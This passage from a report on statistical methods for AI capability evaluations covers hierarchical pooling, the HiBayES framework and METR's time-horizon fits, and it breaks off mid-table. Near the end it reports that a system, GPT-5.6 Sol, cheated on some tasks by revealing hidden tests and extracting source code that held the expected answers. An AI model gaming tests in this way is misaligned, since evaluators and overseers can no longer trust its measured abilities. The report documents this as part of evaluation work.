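The first bracket is the variance that chance alone would produce. For Beta(1, 2), ρ is 0.25, so with three runs per task the variance of the rates is 1.5 times what chance predicts. With one run per task, the second bracket equals 1 whatever ρ is, so single runs can't separate differences between tasks from luck, however many tasks there are.

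In empirical Bayes, the analyst picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable and then treats them as known. A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on α and β, so the intervals include the uncertainty about them. The difference matters most when there are few tasks.

### A logistic model for systems, tasks and families

To estimate a threshold, the analyst combines pooling with the success curve. For system i on task j, which belongs to family f, at dose x:

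logit p = θᵢ − δⱼ − φ_f + bᵢ log₂(x / x₀)

Here θᵢ is the system's ability, δⱼ is how much harder task j is than its family's average, φ_f is how much harder the family is than average, and bᵢ is the slope. The reference dose x₀ works best near the middle of the tested range. The δs, φs and bs each get a normal distribution, and the θs can too. The δs and φs are centred on zero because otherwise we couldn't tell from the data whether the systems were able or the tasks were easy. If the dose is human working time, δⱼ is the difficulty that the time rating doesn't account for.

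The threshold for system i on task j follows as before:

log₂(x_q / x₀) = (logit q − θᵢ + δⱼ + φ_f) / bᵢ

With few data, the slope should be pooled most strongly, often to a single value for all systems. Analysts can test the assumption of a shared slope on data covering many systems, such as METR's. In the twelve-run evaluation described earlier, Fieller's interval for the threshold was unbounded because the runs couldn't rule out a flat curve. If other systems' runs had already established a slope of 0.908 per doubling, only the curve's height would be uncertain, and the 95% interval would be 1.1 to 7.4 million tokens, the same interval that the delta method gave without enough evidence to justify it.

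Task difficulties suit partial pooling because a suite usually has enough tasks to estimate their spread. Family effects are harder to pool because most suites have only a few families, so the spread between them needs a prior based on outside knowledge. Dropping the family term is worse, since the model would then leave out the correlation within families. The new system's ability should get a wide prior because it is the quantity the evaluation is meant to measure, and pulling it towards older systems' abilities would hide an improvement.

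### Estimating the spread from three or four groups

Even if we knew the true logits of four task families exactly, their standard deviation would be a poor estimate of τ for the population of families. The 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed standard deviation. With three families it would run from 0.52 to 6.3 times, and with twenty from 0.76 to 1.5 times.

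In practice the logits are noisy as well. A common estimate of τ² is the variance among the families' estimates minus se². If the true spread among four families is as large as the noise (τ = se), this estimate is zero or negative about 32% of the time. The analyst then sets τ to zero and pools completely, even though the families differ.

A prior on τ prevents this, but it also has a large influence on the answer. Take four families with estimated logits of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which correspond to success rates of 18%, 38%, 62% and 82%. Each has a standard error of 0.71, about what eight runs near 50% success would give. With a flat prior on the group mean and half-normal priors of different scales on τ, the results are:

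| Scale of the prior on τ | Average weight on a family's own runs | Estimate for the strongest family |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 73% |

Every row uses the same runs, so an evaluator should refit the model with the prior's scale halved and doubled, and report how far the threshold moves. Refitting with each family left out in turn is also worthwhile, because one unusual family among four can account for most of the estimated spread.

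Converting τ into success rates makes the scale easier to choose. If the average family has a 50% success rate, τ = 1 puts about two-thirds of families between 27% and 73%. With τ = 0.1, the range is 48% to 52%, which is implausibly narrow for task families that test different skills. A scale of about 1 seems a reasonable starting point.

The prior on the group's mean can also determine the result. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated two AI systems on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. System B was truly better than system A by 2.5 percentage points on the smallest task and equal on the others. In the simulated data, B answered 115 of the 200 questions correctly and A answered 100, and their scores on the other two tasks were identical. The bootstrap interval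 for the difference in average accuracy included zero. A hierarchical model gave an interval of 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favour, which Longjohn and colleagues present as the correct conclusion.

However, their priors were worth about 4,000 imaginary answers per task and were centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B. With these priors, B comes out about 1.3 points ahead. Almost all of that lead comes from the priors, because B would still have come out about 1.2 points ahead if it had scored exactly the same as A on every task. For their analysis of a real image benchmark, they used a much vaguer prior.

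### The typical task and the average over tasks

A hierarchical model gives two different thresholds, and a report should state which one it uses. One is the dose at which the success rate reaches q on a typical task, meaning one whose difficulty effect is zero. The other is the dose at which the success rate averaged over all tasks reaches q.

If the task effects are symmetric on the logit scale, they cancel at 50%, as in Kutomanov's analysis, and the threshold for the typical task equals the threshold for the average over all tasks. Above 50%, the threshold for the average is higher. For example, if the task effects have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the typical task reaches an 80% success rate at a dose 1.4 logits above the centre. At that dose, a task 2 logits harder has a success rate of 35%, and a task 2 logits easier has 97%. The harder task loses 45 percentage points while the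 easier one gains only 17, because no rate can exceed 100%. The average over all tasks is therefore 70% at that dose, and it doesn't reach 80% until about 2.2 logits above the centre. At 95%, the threshold is 2.9 logits above the centre for the typical task and 4.4 for the average.

With the earlier slope of 0.908 per doubling and a 50% threshold of 2.8 million tokens, the 80% threshold is 8.1 million tokens for the typical task and about 15.5 million for the success rate averaged over tasks. A hierarchical model's coefficients describe the typical task, while a plain logistic curve fitted to all the runs together approximates the average. Two analysts could therefore both correctly report thresholds from the same evaluation that differ by a factor of nearly two. If the task effects are skewed, for instance because a fifth of the tasks are broken, the two thresholds differ even at 50%.

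The threshold for average success is usually the better one to report, since most claims are about how often a system succeeds on a given kind of task. To get it from a hierarchical fit, the analyst simulates many task effects, averages the resulting success probabilities at each dose, and finds the dose where that average crosses q.

### AISI's HiBayES framework

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates AISI's software for this kind of analysis on three sets of results. In the simplest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model draws each domain's logit from a shared normal distribution, with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 on the spread. The pooled estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

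Pooling hardly changed these figures because, with thousands of questions per domain, the shrinkage weight is close to 1. For rates of 47% and 84%, the usual formula of 1.96 standard errors either side gives intervals of 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues call the standard errors misleading, noting that they are narrower than the pooled intervals, but one standard error either side covers only about 68%, so it should be narrower than a 95% interval.

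The overall score did change. Averaging over all questions gives about 78%, because most were reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domain rates. A simple average of those rates would also lie midway, but Luettgau and colleagues doubt its standard error would be reliable.

This model's prior could cause problems in a small evaluation. The two domains differ by about 1.8 logits, which is nearly impossible under a prior of scale 0.1. Here there were enough answers to outweigh the prior. But with ten runs per domain and success near 50%, a spread of 0.1 would give each domain's own results a weight of about 2%.

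The paper's second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Ordinary t-tests showed GPT-4o ahead on two of them, DS-1000 (coding) and BoolQ (reading comprehension), and the hierarchical model showed similar differences. On DS-1000, the pooled intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. The hierarchical model also directly estimates the size of each gap, and it extends to more systems without a separate correction for multiple comparisons.

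The third example most resembles a costly capability evaluation. Four systems attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, with about ten repeats per task. Two of the systems ran at several levels of reasoning effort, which brought the total to 11,650 runs. On most tasks the success rate was either 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues compared three statistical models using WAIC, an estimate of how well a model predicts new data. A beta-binomial model with effects for system, difficulty level, reasoning effort and task did better than both a binomial model with the same effects and a model that left out reasoning effort.

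The beta-binomial model lets the success rate vary separately for each combination of system, task and effort. Since both of the fuller models included a difficulty effect for each task, the improvement presumably comes from tasks that suit one system and not another. If so, a single difficulty number per task is too simple for estimating thresholds. But all three models pooled across tasks, so the comparison doesn't test whether pooling beats separate estimates.

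The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests on its *HiBayES* web page that the framework can reduce how much data an evaluation needs. This is plausible, but none of the three examples measures the reduction, and two of them had thousands of answers per system. According to the *HiBayES* documentation, AISI intends the software for analysts who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models.

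In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe with few runs. With uniform priors, 5 successes in 10 runs gives an interval of 23% to 77%, and 50 in 100 gives 40% to 60%. The second interval lies inside the first, but the true rates could easily differ by 20 points. A better test is to set the largest acceptable difference and compute the posterior probability that the true difference is smaller.

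### Tests on small budgets

A direct test of pooling needs tasks with many recorded runs, so that the tester can hide most of them, estimate from the rest and compare the estimate with the full record. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, did this for 104 pairings of an AI system with a benchmark, with 80 runs per task. They modelled the tasks' success probabilities as a mixture of one to four beta distributions and chose the number of distributions from the data.

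Researchers tried to predict results over k runs from only m observed runs per task. They estimated the probability that all k runs succeed, and the probability of at least one success, averaged over every number of runs from 1 to k. The naive method puts each task's observed success rate straight into the formula, which can be very inaccurate. A system with an 80% success rate on a task has about a one in 700,000 chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. But it has a 33% chance of succeeding in all five observed runs, and the naive method then gives 60 straight successes a probability of 1.

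With m = 5 and k = 60, the mean errors over the two targets, in percentage points, were:

| Collection | Tasks per benchmark | Naive | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first set | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics, second set | 30–53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Graduate-level questions | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The gain was largest where there were thousands of tasks to learn the population from, although Tironi and colleagues note that the collections also differed in their systems and difficulty. Measured against the 80-run record, the mixture needed a median of 15 runs per task to reduce the error to 3 points, while the naive method needed 35.

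Simpler methods did as well or better in several cases. The selected mixture had only one beta distribution in 95% of the fits, so the plain beta-binomial model was nearly always enough. When each task already had at least k runs, an unbiased estimate based on counting combinations of the observed runs beat the mixture in every comparison, and even the naive method beat it on both mathematics sets. Tironi and colleagues recommend the counting estimate when each task has at least k runs, and the mixture for predicting beyond the observed number of runs.

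They also report that all 60 of their 95% intervals for one 30-task contest contained the value from the full record. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because the intervals, about 25 to 30 points wide, allow for variation in which tasks were drawn, while the full record covers the same 30 tasks. The intervals should therefore contain its value more than 95% of the time.

The same mixture method can pool across prompts. With 300 answers spread over 100 prompts for each set of questions from the benchmark MMLU, its average error in estimating how accuracy varied between prompts was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for an alternative that modelled prompt and question effects from the same answers. When given extra information about the wording, the alternative did better than the mixture on some benchmarks and budgets.

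In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether past results from other benchmarks give a better starting point. They used 17.7 million public responses to set the mean of a beta prior for each AI system, gave the prior the weight of two observations, and updated it with up to 31 outcomes from a new benchmark. Their score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, averaged over budgets from 0 to 31 outcomes. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

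Over 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, the fitted prior scored 0.2003, and replacing its mean with 0.5 scored 0.1996. A mean of 0.5 with the weight of two observations is Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, so fitting the prior to millions of responses brought no average improvement over using a uniform one. However, the fitted means had little chance to help, because for 46 of the 79 pairings Ergun and colleagues had too little history for the system and used a general mean, which was already close to 0.5.

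The prior's weight made more difference. With the fitted means, a weight of 8 observations raised the score to 0.209 and a weight of 32 raised it to 0.229. A badly placed mean also hurt the score early on. A mean of 0.1 scored 0.242 overall, though it was almost level with the others after 31 outcomes. Ergun and colleagues had tuned their method, including the weight of two observations, on these same 79 pairings, so that exact weight may not carry over to other evaluations.

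### A pooled estimate from a biology trial

Partial pooling also produced a headline number in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI systems of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure for producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

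So few people finished that the planned analysis could show little either way. Hong and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical logistic model to all five tasks, with an effect for each participant's skill and partial pooling across tasks. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, they estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). The estimate moved from below 1 to above 1 because the model used results from the individual tasks, and the AI group had done better on four of the five.

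Adding participant effects improved the model's fit much more than pooling across tasks did. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted left-out results, on a scale where higher is better. Adding participant effects raised the score by about 54 points. Pooling across tasks, instead of estimating each task separately, raised it by about 2, which is small compared with the scores' standard errors of about 16. The four versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks.

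The 1.42 also depends on the spread between tasks, which the model estimated from five tasks. Hong and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and the interval includes both no effect and a more than doubled success rate. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful for a safety decision. If a new task resembles these five, the trial makes it unlikely that using those systems would increase novices' success rate more than 2.6-fold.

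## Time horizons as a worked case

METR's time horizons are the best-known capability thresholds for AI systems, and METR publishes the results behind them, so anyone can refit the curves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which uses the time skilled people take to complete a task as the dose. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. METR points out that systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, warned that many people overstate its precision.

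### From tasks and runs to a horizon

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. The suite consists of 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench collection. METR (2026) introduced this version in January, increasing the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

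To measure human times, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience, gives them the same instructions as the AI systems, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on the log scale, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid successes, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

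METR then tunes the scaffold on a separate set of tasks and launches six runs of the system on each task in the suite (earlier evaluations typically had eight). Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR also checks whether the token budget was large enough. Each system then gets its own logistic curve:

logit p = β(log h − log t)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Holmes and Schmitt used the same form for mathematics problems. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a shallow slope puts it far below the 50% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

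A model tends to succeed or fail together on tasks in the same family, so METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The square root is a compromise between treating the tasks as independent, which would count the family as 16, and treating them as copies of each other, which would count it as one. The fit uses each task's observed success rate, so extra runs on a task don't increase its weight.

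METR computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore includes the uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite, which a formula based on the number of runs would miss.

In a March note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a strong system, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The two horizons give a slope of 0.41 logits per doubling of task length, so each doubling cuts the odds of success by about a third. On this curve, the system would succeed at 37% of 30-hour tasks, which are longer than any in the suite. The suite therefore has almost no tasks for locating the lower half of the curve.

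### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which Barry describes as a mistake. The penalty acted like a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero, and made every curve a little too shallow.

The penalty's effect on the 50% horizon depends on whether most tasks are shorter or longer than that horizon. For a strong system, most of the suite's tasks are shorter, and a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty made the horizon too long. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and the penalty tended to make it too short. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

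The same thing can happen with any slope prior that peaks at zero, including the half-normal prior used earlier for a dozen runs. A prior centred on the slope that other systems show is safer. When Barry pulled each system's slope towards the average, predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to the point where all systems had the same slope.

### One system under several analyses

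Fixing the penalty still leaves many defensible ways to analyse the same runs. These are some of Barry's results for Opus 4.6, with the shared-slope figure worked out from a related one in the note:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 12 hours |
| Same, with every run on tasks under 15 minutes changed to a success | 9 hours |
| One slope for all systems | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
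| Correction for noisy human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these lie within METR's 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, which Lee (2026) quotes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. But they are all below the headline figure of 12 hours, so that figure looks high.

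Without the failures on easy tasks, Opus 4.6 has a better record but a shorter 50% horizon, at 9 hours. A logistic curve that fits the hour-long tasks implies almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. Opus 4.6 has few results beyond its threshold to constrain the curve, so the shallower curve crosses 50% later. The earlier example of a 90% ceiling had plenty of data on both sides of the threshold, so careless failures on easy tasks made the system look weaker. Removing the easy failures has the opposite effect on Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, which almost doubles to over two hours.

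A few failures on long tasks can also distort the fit. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the old suite, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The model succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but failed all the two-to-four-hour ones. METR's fitted curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and was below the observed success rates for tasks between half an hour and two hours long.

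Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, including one with a 99.5% ceiling, curves with thicker tails, and several that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Estimates for other systems were generally less sensitive to the choice of curve because their horizons were further from the longest tasks in the suite.

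Leaving out the 34 public tasks changed most systems' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that cut came from leaving out RE-Bench. On four of RE-Bench's five problems, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in none to half. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry takes the scores as legitimate. If they are, a handful of tasks of a kind Opus 4.6 happens to be good at account for almost five hours of its horizon.

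### Errors in the human times

The fit treats each task's human time as exact, but these times are estimates. Barry calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports an obvious error in METR's data, which listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

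Random errors of this kind don't cancel out. The tasks with the longest recorded times include many whose recorded time is too high, so a system that solves several "20-hour" tasks may be solving 10-hour ones. To estimate the effect, Barry added artificial noise to the times at several levels, refitted the curve to 200 noisy datasets at each level, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% under METR's fit, but only by 6% with a shared slope. The two methods then give nearly the same horizon, at 7 hours 38 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The extrapolation is uncertain, though, and Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

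Other errors push in the opposite direction. METR's average leaves out people who failed, but a failed attempt is rather like a censored run, since it suggests the task would have taken that person longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. On the other hand, METR thinks its human times are probably too long for experts, because contractors start a task with much less context than professionals have when they do similar work in their jobs.

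ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that doubles all human times also doubles all horizons and leaves the growth rate unchanged. But such an error can change whether a model crosses a decision threshold set at a fixed number of hours. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

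### Four ways to fit the same data

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, compared success curves on METR's data for 26 systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon through average success: they take all tasks of human length t, average a system's success probability over them, and find the t where that average equals q. They then estimate the average with four specifications. Written in the notation of the previous section, with a for ability and d for difficulty, the logit of success for system j is:

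| Specification | Logit of success |
|---|---|
| Separate slopes (METR's own fit) | aⱼ − bⱼ log₂ t |
| One shared slope | aⱼ − b log₂ t |
| Shared spline | aⱼ − b f(log₂ t) |
| Item-response model | aⱼ − b dᵢ, with dᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + φ_F + δᵢ |

With separate slopes, the 26 systems need 52 parameters. Sharing the slope reduces that to 27, and the curves then differ only in position.

The shared spline drops the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. The function f converts log time into difficulty and can bend but never fall. Nguyen and Fithian fix its scale by setting f equal to log time at the shortest and longest tasks. All 26 systems share one f, so all their runs help determine its shape. Barry had earlier given each system its own spline, and that version did not beat the shared slope.

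Item-response models come from educational testing, where they estimate students' ability and question difficulty together. In this model, a task's difficulty is the difficulty expected from its length plus the family and task effects from the previous section, φ_F and δᵢ. The spread of both effects can now vary with task length. The family effect replaces METR's square-root weights with an estimate of how similar tasks in the same family are.

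Like the beta-binomial model in HiBayES, the item-response model lets a system be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian obtain a success curve by averaging the probabilities over new tasks from new families, so the horizon describes average success rather than success on a typical task.

### Which specification predicts best

To compare the specifications, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups. They fitted each specification to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. Splitting by family matters because a near-copy of a test task among the fitted tasks would make the predictions look better than they are.

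They scored the predictions in four ways. The log score is the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), so it penalizes confident mistakes severely. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The other two scores test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For a horizon at level q, the penalty is q for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 1 − q for a success on a longer task. At q = 80%, these penalties are 0.8 and 0.2. If the true success rate at some length is exactly 80%, the expected penalty for a task of that length is 0.16 whether the horizon is placed above or below it, so the expected score is best when the horizon is placed where the true success rate crosses 80%. To reduce noise, they averaged each horizon score over levels within 5 percentage points of q.

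They calculated each of the four scores with three weightings, which gave 12 measures. The weightings were equal weight for every task, equal weight for every family, and METR's square-root compromise.

The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 measures (the exception was the 50% horizon score with equal task weights). The shared spline and the item-response model both beat the shared slope on all 12. Every measure uses the same runs and the same families, so these results are not independent confirmations. The advantage of the spline and the item-response model over the shared slope is largest for systems in the middle of the capability range. For most individual systems, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so the evidence comes mainly from adding up small gains over many systems.

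For an evaluator with few runs, the shared slope seems the most useful result. It is as simple as METR's fit, it also came out best in Barry's comparison, and it lowers the estimate for a strong system from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes. For the strongest systems, the spline and the item-response model add little, since their curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

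The new curves differ most from the old ones for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. In METR's suite, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so f is nearly flat in that range and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

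A flat curve also makes a horizon hard to locate. Barry's shared-slope figures imply a slope of roughly 0.58 logits per doubling. At that slope, an uncertainty of 0.3 logits in a system's ability makes its horizon uncertain by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. If the curve were five times flatter, the same uncertainty in ability would make the horizon uncertain by a factor of six. The ratio −a/b had the same problem earlier, where a small denominator magnified every error.

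Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, the abilities from the item-response model match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the item-response model's own horizons do. The straight-line fit seems to rank and space the systems well by ability, using their results on every task, but its conversion of ability into human minutes goes wrong in the flat stretch. A reader who only wants to compare systems could use the abilities directly, but would lose the units that made the horizon easy to understand.

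### Why six runs count for less than six

If the shared-slope curve described every task correctly and all runs were independent, about 60% of system-task pairs would have runs that all succeeded or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% did.

METR gives a similar example for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs of a task would all agree only 3% of the time. So a 50% success rate at some task length mostly means that the system can do half the tasks of that length and not the others.

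One run still doesn't influence the next, so six runs give six independent pieces of evidence about the system's success rate on that task. They give much less evidence about the average over tasks, which the success curve measures. As in the earlier beta-binomial formula, the correlation ρ between runs that share a task multiplies the variance of the average of n runs by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A beta distribution with a mean of 50% makes two-thirds of six-run sets unanimous, as in the GPT-5 example, when ρ is about 0.7. The multiplier is then 4.5, so six runs on one task give about as much information about the average over tasks as 1.3 runs on separate tasks. Even unlimited repeats would be equivalent to no more than 1/ρ runs on separate tasks, or about 1.4.

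Treating METR's thousand or more runs as independent therefore produces intervals that are much too narrow. METR's bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole families and tasks. The item-response model avoids it by estimating the correlation, which gives less weight to pairs with many repeats.

### At the edge of the suite

The suite needs tasks that the system usually fails to put an upper limit on its horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its interval extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the suite. In some bootstrap samples, most of the long tasks are ones it can do, and the fitted curve then crosses 50% at a task length far beyond the data.

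In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its published horizons and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. The lower end of an interval is still useful near that limit. For example, the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 would be good evidence that it had passed a threshold of four hours, but couldn't show whether it had passed one of 40 hours.

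GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that METR tested in June, added the problem of cheating. In some runs it found a way to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public system METR had tested on the same scaffold. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
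|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A run that cheated doesn't show whether the system could have solved the task honestly, so its true result is missing. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the system couldn't have, and counting it as a success assumes that it would have. The honest horizon probably lies between the two resulting estimates, but they differ by a factor of more than 20. Discarding the runs assumes that the system cheats no more often on tasks it can't solve than on tasks it can. It also removed all the data for several long tasks, the ones that could have set an upper limit. The upper end of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is effectively no limit.

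METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Because the runs could not settle the question, METR relied mainly on its prior, which was based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities.

Some later estimates don't use task results. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, Benjamin Todd estimated from Anthropic's internal capability index that the strongest available systems could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between index scores and horizons continues beyond the range where anyone has measured it. Naam contrasts such figures with data on real work inside AI companies. In that data, systems succeed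 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because an expert working on familiar code needs much less time than METR's contractors would for the same task.

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, systems had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

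Longer tasks could restore the missing upper limits, but researchers would have to check separately how human time relates to difficulty for those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight line should continue past 30 hours. If the curve has another flat stretch there, a system could pass from a two-day to a two-week horizon with only a small gain in ability, and a logistic fit would not reveal it.

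## How success changes with elicitation effort

METR estimates time horizons by varying the task while keeping each system's effort roughly constant. For questions about misuse, it is more natural to keep the tasks the same and vary the effort.

### Repeated runs and repeated attempts

Evaluators run a system several times on the same task for two different reasons. One is to measure p, the probability that a single run succeeds. More runs then narrow the interval around p but leave p itself unchanged. The other is to imitate someone who keeps trying until an attempt works. The attempts are then a form of effort, and the quantity to estimate is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For a single task and independent attempts,

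pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The counting estimate that Tironi and colleagues recommend avoids the bias of putting the observed success rate into this formula. If s of n runs succeeded, and n is at least k, it is

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For 2 successes in 10 runs, this puts pass@5 at 78%, whereas the observed rate of 20% would give 67%.

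A few runs give very little information about pass@k. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a per-attempt success rate of p = 45%, and a system with that rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts more than 99% of the time.

The average success rate over a suite doesn't determine pass@k either. If p is 10% on every task, 32 attempts will solve 97% of them, but if the system always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, 32 attempts will still solve only 10%. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI systems 32 attempts at each of many arithmetic problems, in sets of 50. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest system solved 8% of the problems at the first attempt and 98% within 32. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, a larger system solved 14% at the first attempt but only 84% within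 32. It would have reached 99% if it had a 14% chance on every problem, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy for an attack that either works or doesn't, but much harder for medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best submission. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where systems often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

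### Raising the token cap

McFadyen and colleagues tested six systems, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. They made five runs per task in each of the two feedback conditions, under caps well above those in most published evaluations. They also reused AISI's results on The Last Ones and on 71 short hacking challenges capped at 50 million tokens per run. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual cap to the tested cap. Where the usual cap is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the cap.

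| Benchmark | Usual cap | Tested cap | Gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
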